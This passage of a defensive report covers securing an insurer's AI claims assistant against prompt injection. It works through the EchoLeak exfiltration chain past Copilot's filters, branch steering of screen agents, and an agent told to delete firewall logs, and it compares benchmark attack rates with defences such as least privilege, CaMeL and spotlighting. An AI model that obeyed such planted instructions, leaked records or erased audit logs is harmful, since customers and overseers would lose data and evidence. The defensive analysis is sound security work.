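- Staff have stopped the assistant and recovered a test payment in a drill.
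- Named people are responsible for its access, its monitoring and its incidents.

The last condition follows NCSC advice from May, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises. The NCSC adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

Tasks should also be able to move back a stage. A new model version or a newly connected tool can invalidate old results, so the insurer should repeat its tests after each such change and move a task back if it fails. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, recommends triggering these tests automatically. She would continuously test agents with access to sensitive data and test lower-risk ones only periodically.

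### The benefits an organisation gives up by waiting

The agencies put resilience ahead of efficiency, but they don't say how much efficiency an organisation should be willing to lose by being cautious. The NCSC itself expects agents to bring significant benefits, particularly for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk work.

The insurer can estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose the assistant could approve 40,000 small payments a year that now take an employee three minutes each, and employees cost £25 an hour. Keeping employees in charge then takes 2,000 hours and costs £50,000 a year. If each payment is capped at £300, that cost is justified only if employees would prevent at least 167 false payments a year that the assistant would have made, or about one in 240. If the insurer expects far fewer, it can justify a short trial but not an indefinite delay.

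The same reasoning supports waiting a long time before letting the assistant search all customer records. Few claims require such a search, so the insurer loses little by waiting, while a leak could affect every customer and can't be undone. It may therefore make sense to allow capped payments sooner than tasks that sound more harmless, such as searching for information.

In cyber defence, waiting can reduce security. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that AI-enabled attacks will grow while autonomous defence may struggle to keep up. Defenders, unlike attackers, have to worry about breaking the systems involved. Even so, he advises defenders to automate the lowest-risk actions first, which often means having the AI advise a person.

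Many small companies would probably give up little at first by following the agencies' advice. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* cites a survey in which 43% of small and medium-sized Australian businesses reported some use of AI between December 2025 and February 2026. Few used it for anything as complex as agents. A business that starts with drafts and summaries can expand later, when tests may be better. Keeping that option open has some value while estimates of loss are as poor as they are now.

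### Staff who turn to unapproved tools

If the official system does too little, employees may use their own AI tools. Help Net Security reports several figures from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind an AI security standard. In 2025, 63% of employees who used AI tools pasted sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts. One in five organisations reported a breach linked to unauthorised AI use. These breaches cost an average of $670,000 more than standard security incidents because organisations detected them late and struggled to establish what had been exposed.

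These numbers are evidence that unapproved use is common and can be expensive, but not that strict rules cause it, because none of them comes from a comparison of strict and permissive organisations. Employees might paste data into personal accounts because their employer forbids AI, because it has no rule, or because they prefer the tool they use at home. The consortium also has an interest in making the problem look serious.

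The objection is strongest against a complete ban. A claims handler with a long queue mostly wants help reading and summarising files, and the first stage provides that in a system the insurer can monitor. A personal chatbot can't pay a claim, but it can expose a medical report. An instruction hidden in a document could also distort the chatbot's summary without leaving a trace in the insurer's logs. The insurer should therefore release the summarising tool early and hold back only the tasks that act on a claim.

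### The vagueness of "low-risk"

The agencies never define a low-risk task, so two managers could apply their rule to the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions. The agencies do recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), for example, introduces a more detailed framework to help organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks of agents.

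The NCSC has also outlined a way to estimate how risky a defensive action is, but Chismon says more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk.

An organisation can manage without that proof if it judges a task by the access the agent is given to do it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The permissions granted for a seemingly routine task allowed the agent to destroy evidence.

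The same could happen at the insurer if its usage policy said the assistant only writes summaries while the payment tool was still connected. A planted instruction could then trigger a payment, so the decision about use gives no protection against an attacker until someone removes the assistant's access to the tool.

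## The view that limits on access and actions come first

Developers can remove only some of an assistant's tools, because it needs the others to be useful. Supporters of containment assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they first build ordinary software that limits what it can do with the remaining tools.

David C of the NCSC advises designers to concentrate on such safeguards instead of just trying to keep hostile content away from the model. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes more bluntly in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They would build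 agents for narrow jobs and make sure that untrusted content can't trigger a harmful action once the model has read it.

These endorsements are not fully independent, because David C cites the design-patterns paper and two of that paper's patterns build on a proposal Willison made in 2023. Still, they support the same practical programme, which ranges from small changes in existing tools to a complete redesign of the system.

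### Least privilege for each task

The insurer can restrict lookups to the policy named in the claim by having the application fill in the policy number from the claim file before the model starts work. The model can then retrieve that policy but no others.

The payment tool can work the same way. The model supplies an amount, and the software sends the money to the bank account on the policy, allows one payment per claim and applies the £300 cap. A hijacked model could still make one false payment, but it couldn't redirect the money or repeat the payment.

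In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos recommends that a separate program hold the passwords and keys an agent's tools need and add them to the agent's requests, so that they never appear in the model's prompt. If the agent writes the web address for a request, however, a hijacked agent could still send the request, including the key, to an attacker's server. In what McKerchar calls a sealed tool, the separate program writes the whole request, including the address, and the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters.

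McKerchar found no single project that provides a complete version of this, but for an insurer with three or four internal tools, building it is fairly ordinary programming. A sandbox is not a substitute, because an agent whose job requires both confidential data and internet access can still leak the data from inside one.

### Giving the model no more rights than the content's author

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A motorist may view their own policy and add documents to their own claim but may not approve a payment, so a model that has read the motorist's photograph can't approve one either.

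The rule doesn't depend on detecting anything, so it works equally well for photographs, scans and recordings. But it is strict. The claim file also contains a garage's estimate, and the garage has no right to see the motorist's policy, so a model that had read the estimate would lose access to the policy record. The model needs that record in order to check what the motorist's insurance covers. To follow the rule fully, the insurer would need one model to read the files and something else to look up the policy and make the payment.

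### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an agent could leak data. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (he includes images) and a way to communicate with the outside world. The claims assistant has all three, because it looks up policy records, reads claimants' files and sends email. Its job requires reading those files, so the insurer has to restrict its access to records or its ability to send email.

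The test covers only theft. An assistant with no private data and no email could still approve a false claim. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

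An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it without private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user approves the draft.

The claims assistant has two of the properties while it only writes summaries for employees, and it gains the third when it starts approving small payments. The £300 cap doesn't check whether a claim is genuine, so it is hard to count as the reliable check Meta asks for. An insurer that allows capped payments without an employee's approval is accepting a residual risk that the Rule of Two would not allow.

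That may be a sensible choice, because the rule ignores amounts. It treats an assistant that can read one policy record the same as one that can read a million. The rule is most useful as a first check on a new design, since a manager can apply it in an afternoon without estimating probabilities. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can pass and still fail in use, for example because a user confirms a warning without reading it.

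An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The claims assistant could likewise check a garage's website, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the policy record.

### EchoLeak and the outbound channels

Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers found ways to steal data, including ChatGPT, Slack and several Google products. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. For example, *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon stopped its Q assistant from displaying links after the assistant proved vulnerable to data theft.

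EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how easily such a route can stay open. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data by sending an employee a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

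Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, and said it had no evidence of real attacks. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three defences.

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that screened for planted instructions | The attacker worded the email as an ordinary request to its human reader |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed an alternative way of writing a link |
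| A browser rule that blocked images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |

Only the classifier screened for hostile content. The link filter and the browser rule were ordinary software that limited what could leave. The filter failed because it did not cover one format, and the rule failed because it allowed a service that would fetch any address. EchoLeak is therefore evidence against badly specified limits as well as against relying on screening.

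A ban on automatically loading any address the model had written was the limit most likely to have broken the chain. Reddy and Gujral similarly expect the automatic leak to fail against a strict rule on where images may come from, or against a separate server that fetches only images the application has approved. They based these predictions on published accounts and ran no experiments.

Banning automatic loading would still leave links that the employee might click. In February 2024, a researcher found a way to steal data from Copilot through such a link, and *Trust No AI* dates Microsoft's fix to that July. Removing links as well as remote images closes both routes.

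Another limit would have acted earlier. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This seems right, because an email that never enters the prompt can't influence the answer, although their table marks the measure as failing to stop the automatic leak. The drawback is that Copilot would sometimes miss a relevant email from a customer.

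The insurer can close most of its outbound channels by having the assistant choose from fixed messages. The model picks "missing document" and "repair invoice" from two lists, and the software writes the email without links or images. Restricting email to the address on the policy would not stop data from reaching a dishonest claimant, who owns that address. If the assistant could read other customers' records, it could email those records to the claimant without breaking the restriction. The insurer therefore needs the limit on lookups as well.

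### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that give untrusted content little influence over a system's actions. "LLM" in the pattern names stands for large language model.

| Pattern | How it works | What a planted instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A hostile request can lead the model to pick the wrong action from the list |
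| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted content | Change what goes into an action, such as the text of an email |
| LLM map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a final step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted content. Software passes on the reader's output without showing it to the planner | Falsify a value that a tool then uses |
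| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated readers | Falsify a value that the program then uses |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Distort a search that the model ran before the deletion |

The action-selector pattern is simple to build but loses much of the flexibility that makes a language model useful. Plan-then-execute suits tasks with predictable steps, such as sending someone today's schedule, but not tasks in which one result determines the next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

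Their example closest to the claims assistant is a system that screens CVs. A separate model reads each CV and reduces it to a fixed format, such as years of experience and highest degree, and a final step ranks the candidates. A hidden instruction in one CV can improve that candidate's score but can't affect how the system reads anybody else's. The insurer could use a separate model to read each claim file for the same reason.

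### A photograph that becomes three fields

Suppose, for example, that an isolated model reads the photograph of the dented door. It has no tools and can't see the policy record. It must return three fields, and ordinary software rejects any answer that doesn't fit that format.

| Field | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Damage type | Dent, scratch, broken glass or other |
| Date | A date between the start of the policy and today |
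| Amount | An estimated repair cost from £0 to £5,000 |

The rest of the system receives only these fields. If the photograph contains text telling the assistant to email out customer records, the reader may try to obey, but it has no email tool and none of the fields can hold the request. This protection works whether the text is in plain view, too faint for a person to see or visible only after resizing, because the software doesn't have to recognise it. A voice note can go through a similar reader that returns the date of the accident and whether another vehicle was involved.

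The fields can still contain false values. The hidden text could tell the reader to report £290 for a repair worth £90, and the software would accept it because £290 is a valid amount below the payment cap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could also improve their ranking by sending a good-looking CV. A claimant can likewise inflate an estimate without knowing anything about AI. Hidden text is harder to catch, though, because an employee might notice an inflated estimate but would see nothing wrong with the photograph.

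To catch false values, the insurer has to compare them with something the claimant doesn't control, such as the garage's own record of the job or the usual price of repairing that door. Asking a second model to check the same photograph is weaker, because the hidden text might fool that model too.

Free text is a more serious gap. A claims manager may reasonably want a fourth field for a description of the damage, but a few hundred characters are enough to carry an instruction. If a model with tools later reads the description, the insurer loses much of the benefit of isolating the reader. The insurer could show the description only to employees, as plain text without working links, or replace it with more lists. A short length limit makes an instruction harder to fit but doesn't rule one out.

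Even a yes-or-no field can cause harm if an important action depends on it. For example, if an "urgent" field lets a claim skip review, every claimant has a way to avoid it. The insurer should therefore decide what each value can trigger as well as what type of value to allow.

### How CaMeL tracks where each value came from

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, a code-then-execute system, in 2025 to address a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. Isolating the model that reads untrusted content stops an attacker from choosing the system's actions, but a planted instruction can still change a value that an action uses, such as the address an email is sent to.

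Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose an employee asks the claims assistant to email the garage named in an estimate and request the missing invoice.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the estimate. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
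2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs the garage's address, the interpreter gives the estimate to an isolated reader, which has no tools and must return an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may see it. These tags are called capabilities, and any value that the program derives from the address keeps a record of where it came from.
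5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and the garage isn't on the insurer's approved list, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that run whenever the program calls a tool. An instruction planted in the estimate can change the address, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the tag that marks the address as untrusted.

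*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. The simpler defences were limiting which tools the agent could use, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's instruction after that text. The drop in completed tasks with CaMeL was comparatively modest.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested only one part of CaMeL, the split between planner and reader, on a small open model. None of 210 attacks succeeded against it, whereas 32.5% succeeded against SecAlign, which trains a model to resist planted commands. The split system also completed nine of ten ordinary tasks, but that is a very small sample, and the tasks suited it because the plan didn't depend on what the page contained. The split limits agents more when they must read something before deciding what to do.

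Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies are too strict, the system will ask employees for approval so often that they may start to approve requests without checking them. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. An insurer can give that job to its security staff, but it has to include their time in the cost.

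### Why agents that operate a screen are harder to split

Some deployers need an agent that operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, perhaps because an old claims program has no other interface. CaMeL's policies rely on tools with clear meanings, such as "send this email to this address". But a screen agent's main tool is "click at this position", and the same click could open a file, delete it or follow an attacker's link, depending on what is on the screen.

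A screenshot also mixes trusted and untrusted content. The program's own buttons may appear beside a message from a claimant, and an attacker can draw something that looks like a button. The agent normally needs to see the screen after each step to decide what to do next, but the planner in a split system must not see untrusted content.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by having the planner write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation the agent might meet. CaMeL plans on AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. Plans for operating a screen averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallbacks the agent never used.

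Foerster and colleagues report that the split agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of 109 tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. On the first attempt, it completed only 28% of the tasks. The lower figure is more relevant to an insurer that has to act on a claim once. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which gives a rough idea of the extra cost of running the model.

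It also left the agent open to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an attack that adds no steps to the agent's plan. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the reader reported it as genuine. The agent then followed the branch for dismissing cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site. Their attacks could also defeat two further defences, one that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and another that used a second model to check the reader's answer.

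*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) proposes a different split called SA-CUA. The planner sees only the screen regions that fixed rules identify as trusted, and an isolated reader sees everything else. Before the planner can use a value from the reader, software must check it against a trusted source that the attacker can't influence. For example, it might compare a colleague's email address with the user's contact book.

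The table shows their results with one open model, Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Hostile instructions told the agent to do something extra, while false values replaced a detail that the task needed, such as a colleague's email address.

| Agent | Success rate of hostile instructions | Tasks completed despite those instructions | Success rate of false values | Ordinary computer tasks completed |
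|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2% | 95.4% | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| CaMeL adapted to screens | 0% | 18.5% | 0% | 8.3% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 0% | 30.6% |

SA-CUA remained far more useful than the adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. With another model, it used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times when the system could reuse stored parts of its prompt. It also doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still post private information publicly.

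The zeros come from attacks prepared in advance, so they are weaker evidence than an adaptive test would give. Even so, the results support giving an agent narrow tools instead of a screen wherever possible. If an old claims program has a database behind it, building a tool that reads one record may be cheaper than securing an agent that can click anywhere.

### Whether the limits cost too much

McKerchar supports containment but concedes that it conflicts with what people want from agents, which is to read their data, understand information from outside and take action. That combination recreates the lethal trifecta. He has seen pilot projects fail because the organisation restricted the agent until it was no longer useful. SA-CUA's low completion rate on ordinary tasks also suggests that containment makes agents less useful.

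This objection is strongest for general-purpose agents. The claims assistant does the same few jobs, and most need one policy record, one bank account and a short list of standard emails. Restricting it to these will rarely hinder an employee. The insurer can count the exceptions by logging every request the software refuses and checking how many came from honest claims.

Engineering cost is a better reason to stop partway. Suppose the insurer faces 20 successful attacks a year, each costing £32,000 if there are no limits. Of this, £25,000 comes from leaked records, £4,000 from false payments, £2,000 from larger claims that employees approve after reading a misleading summary, and £1,000 from fraudulent emails. All the figures in this example, including the costs and effects of the limits, are illustrative assumptions.

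| Limit added | Yearly cost of the addition | Loss per successful attack | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | £32,000 | £640,000 |
| Least privilege for each task | £20,000 | £4,300 | £86,000 |
| Closed outbound channels | £15,000 | £2,600 | £52,000 |
| Isolated reader with typed fields | £15,000 | £1,100 | £22,000 |
| Full CaMeL-style system | £100,000 | £0 at best | £0 at best |

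Least privilege would pay for itself if it contained one successful attack a year. Closing the outbound channels would have to contain about nine a year to cover its cost, the isolated reader ten, and the full CaMeL-style system 91. An insurer that is very unsure how many attacks it faces can therefore be fairly confident that least privilege is worth buying, but much less confident about the full CaMeL-style system.

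These numbers depend on the order in which the defences are bought, as they did with screening and tighter access. The ranking would also change for an assistant that investigates fraud by searching every customer's claims. It needs that access to do its job, so least privilege would prevent less of the loss, and an expensive design might be worth its price.

The insurer has reason to pay for these limits even if models are getting better at resisting attacks. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their hardest attacks against Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards, and it resisted all ten and completed every task. The same attacks hijacked Claude Sonnet 5 twice, both times through an email from a lookalike sender. The Opus 5 result is encouraging, but a system that failed against a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of resisting ten in a row. The insurer would also have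 to trust that each new version of the model was at least as resistant, whereas a limit on lookups stays in place when the model changes.

### What companies use now

McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted either of two more ambitious designs, CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Most agent products offered some kind of sandbox, but users often had to switch it on.

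Default settings vary and change quickly. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs each task in a sandbox by default, without access to the computer's files or network. It describes Anthropic's Claude Code as read-only until the user authorises a change. But Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode", which asks for permission less often, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Deployers should check the settings of the version they have bought rather than rely on a description that is a few months old.

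Most of these products are for programmers, so they are only a rough guide to what insurers use. Still, they suggest that a deployer can't expect to buy a CaMeL-style system ready-made and would have to build and maintain much of it. The cheaper limits depend less on the supplier, because the insurer's own staff can build them whichever model it rents.

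## The view that hostile content should be stopped first

Access limits do not stop some attacks, such as a hidden instruction that leads the claims assistant to write a misleading summary or report a false repair cost. Defences that make hidden instructions less likely to work reduce the losses from these attacks and all the others, including losses the insurer did not anticipate.

Defences that stop hostile content are also quick to install. Engineers have to set up least privilege separately for each tool in each application, but an insurer with ten AI applications could switch them all to a model that better resists injection, or route their traffic through one screening service, without redesigning any of them. If most attackers copy known tricks, either change could stop most attacks within weeks.

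The four main methods differ in who can use them.

| Method | Who can use it | What the deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a sturdier model | Any deployer that can change models | Compare test results, switch and retest |
| Train the model to rank instructions | The model's developer, or a deployer with an open model and staff who can train it | Usually, ask the supplier for results |
| Mark untrusted text | Any deployer that assembles its own prompts | Change the code that builds the prompt |
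| Screen with a classifier | Any deployer, with a bought product or its own | Pay for it, set its sensitivity and clear false alarms |

### Choosing a sturdier model

A deployer that rents its model can often switch to another by editing a setting and repeating its tests, and models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection. Developers publish test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports results from an indirect-injection test it built with the security firm Gray Swan, two government AI institutes and other developers. Participants in a competition attacked leading models in 28 scenarios, trying to cause harm such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment. For the test, Anthropic used 1,130 of the attacks that had worked well across several models.

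OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks and from OpenAI's internal tests, which use an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* has the internal results for the three GPT-5.6 models. Lower figures are better in all three columns, and a dash marks a missing figure.

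| Model | Anthropic's card: success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's card: success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's internal indirect tests: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | 3.32% |
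| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | 2.94% |

The scores of 8.5% and 2.0% don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra, because they come from different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on the other, so the second set may be harder. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have included some, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

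Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models in Anthropic's card and the strongest in OpenAI's internal tests, so an insurer choosing between them would learn very little from either ranking.

A good score for one model is weak evidence of how others with similar names will perform. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87% for that model. If this figure comes from the same tests as Astra's 0.21%, attacks on Sol succeed about 14 times as often.

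### The same model in different jobs

A model's resistance also depends on its task. The next table shows Anthropic's tests of three of its models with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting) and without added safeguards. In all three tests, the attackers had refined their methods through earlier attempts.

| Model | Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Operating a screen: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Browsing: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
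|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 appears to resist prompt injection very well except when it uses a browser. Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied even more between environments. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a coding environment, whereas an attacker who made 200 attempts on a system that operated a screen had a 78.6% chance of success.

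The rates in the table are per attempt. The results look much worse per scenario, because at least one attack on Opus 5 worked in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. The per-attempt rate suits an insurer worried about many fraudsters who each try once, and the per-scenario rate suits one worried about a single fraudster who keeps trying.

The number of attempts matters just as much. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for a hundred would have been about 99%. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so a supplier's one-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate the rate for many attempts.

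Developers also replace their tests. Anthropic has retired one benchmark and OpenAI two because recent models score near the maximum. This is sensible for research, but it means buyers can't follow one series of results over the years. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only one kind of connection and used attacks OpenAI already knew about.

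### Independent comparisons

Cisco tested 15 closed models from five developers, using 30,090 single prompts and another 6,986 prompts across 1,456 conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

The models ranked differently on the two kinds of test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations despite a relatively high one for single prompts. Switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its conversation rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a deployer should test the exact configuration it plans to use.

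Cisco's attacks came from the person talking to the model. The results are relevant when a claimant argues with a chatbot, but they don't measure how well a model resists text hidden in a scan.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long tasks that are closer to office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says the benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security services, so it benefits from finding weaknesses, but a buyer who had seen no successful attack on that model might have thought it immune.

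Some headlines present ratings of agents as if they were results of attack tests. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) says in its full title that only 11% of agents "survive" a hostile document, but that figure is the share of 100 agents that an assessment rated as having both high exposure and strong controls.

The insurer can draw up a shortlist from published scores. To choose from it, the insurer should run the same few hundred attacks against each candidate, using its own file types, instructions and planned settings.

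### Training a model to rank its instructions

Much of the improvement in these scores comes from training. Developers teach models an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a model does what an instruction asks.

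Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's order as system, developer, user, tool. Tools include search engines and anything else that returns outside content. Their rule starts with every possible response and works down the ranking. Each source's instructions narrow the set of acceptable responses, unless they would leave it empty, in which case the model ignores them. If B is the set of responses still acceptable and C the set that the next source would accept, the rule is:

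- B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets have any response in common.
- B stays as it is if they have none.

Suppose the insurer's instructions forbid the assistant to disclose other customers' records, and a scanned estimate contains an instruction to send them. The two instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the one in the estimate. But if the estimate contains an instruction to send a copy of the claim to another address, and no higher-ranked instruction forbids that, the rule taken literally allows it. The insurer should therefore state in its own instructions that claim files are to be treated as evidence and never as orders. It must also make sure its application puts the files in the lowest-ranked role.

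Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks in which a second model wrote a conflicting instruction, tried it, and revised it using the result. They kept the tasks simple so that failures would come from ranking the instructions badly rather than from a lack of ability, and they graded the answers with ordinary code. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

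After training, the model's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its quality fell slightly elsewhere. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model dropped from 71% to 66%, and its score for users' preferences dropped from 46% to 40%. OpenAI has released the training data, so a deployer with an open model could use it too.

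OpenAI has since expanded this approach with GPT-Red, which trains against defending models so that each side improves. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), one early attack it found used text forged in the style of a model's reasoning, which exploits the same weakness as Ye and colleagues' attack. It worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now works against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

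Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. The second figure is the relevant one for a system that reads claimants' files.

Training may not make models follow the instruction hierarchy reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the hierarchy as brittle in recent tests of commercial models, which sometimes give too much weight to the lower-ranked request. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

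Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A supplier that advertises training on millions of attacks should be able to say how much those attacks differ.

### Marking untrusted text

A deployer can mark untrusted text without changing the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). All three include an instruction explaining the marks and telling the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

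- **Delimiting** puts a symbol at the start and end of the untrusted text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in it with an unusual character.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code that the model can read.

Hines and colleagues used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. An attacker who learns which symbols the deployer uses can get around delimiting by adding them to the hostile text. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 mostly still performed well.

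The attacks were variations on one simple trick and the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about present systems. A later paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), explains some of the effect. It describes a version of the defence that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. This version worked mainly by breaking up the words that triggered the model, which suggests that the model had not learned a general distinction between instructions and data. The defence would probably work less well in some languages.

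Microsoft now uses spotlighting as one layer among several, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. That approach seems about right for the insurer too. Marking the text of scans and transcripts might take a programmer a few days, and it is worth doing even if it stops only the simplest attacks. Spotlighting can't mark words that the model reads directly from a photograph.

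### Classifiers at a gateway

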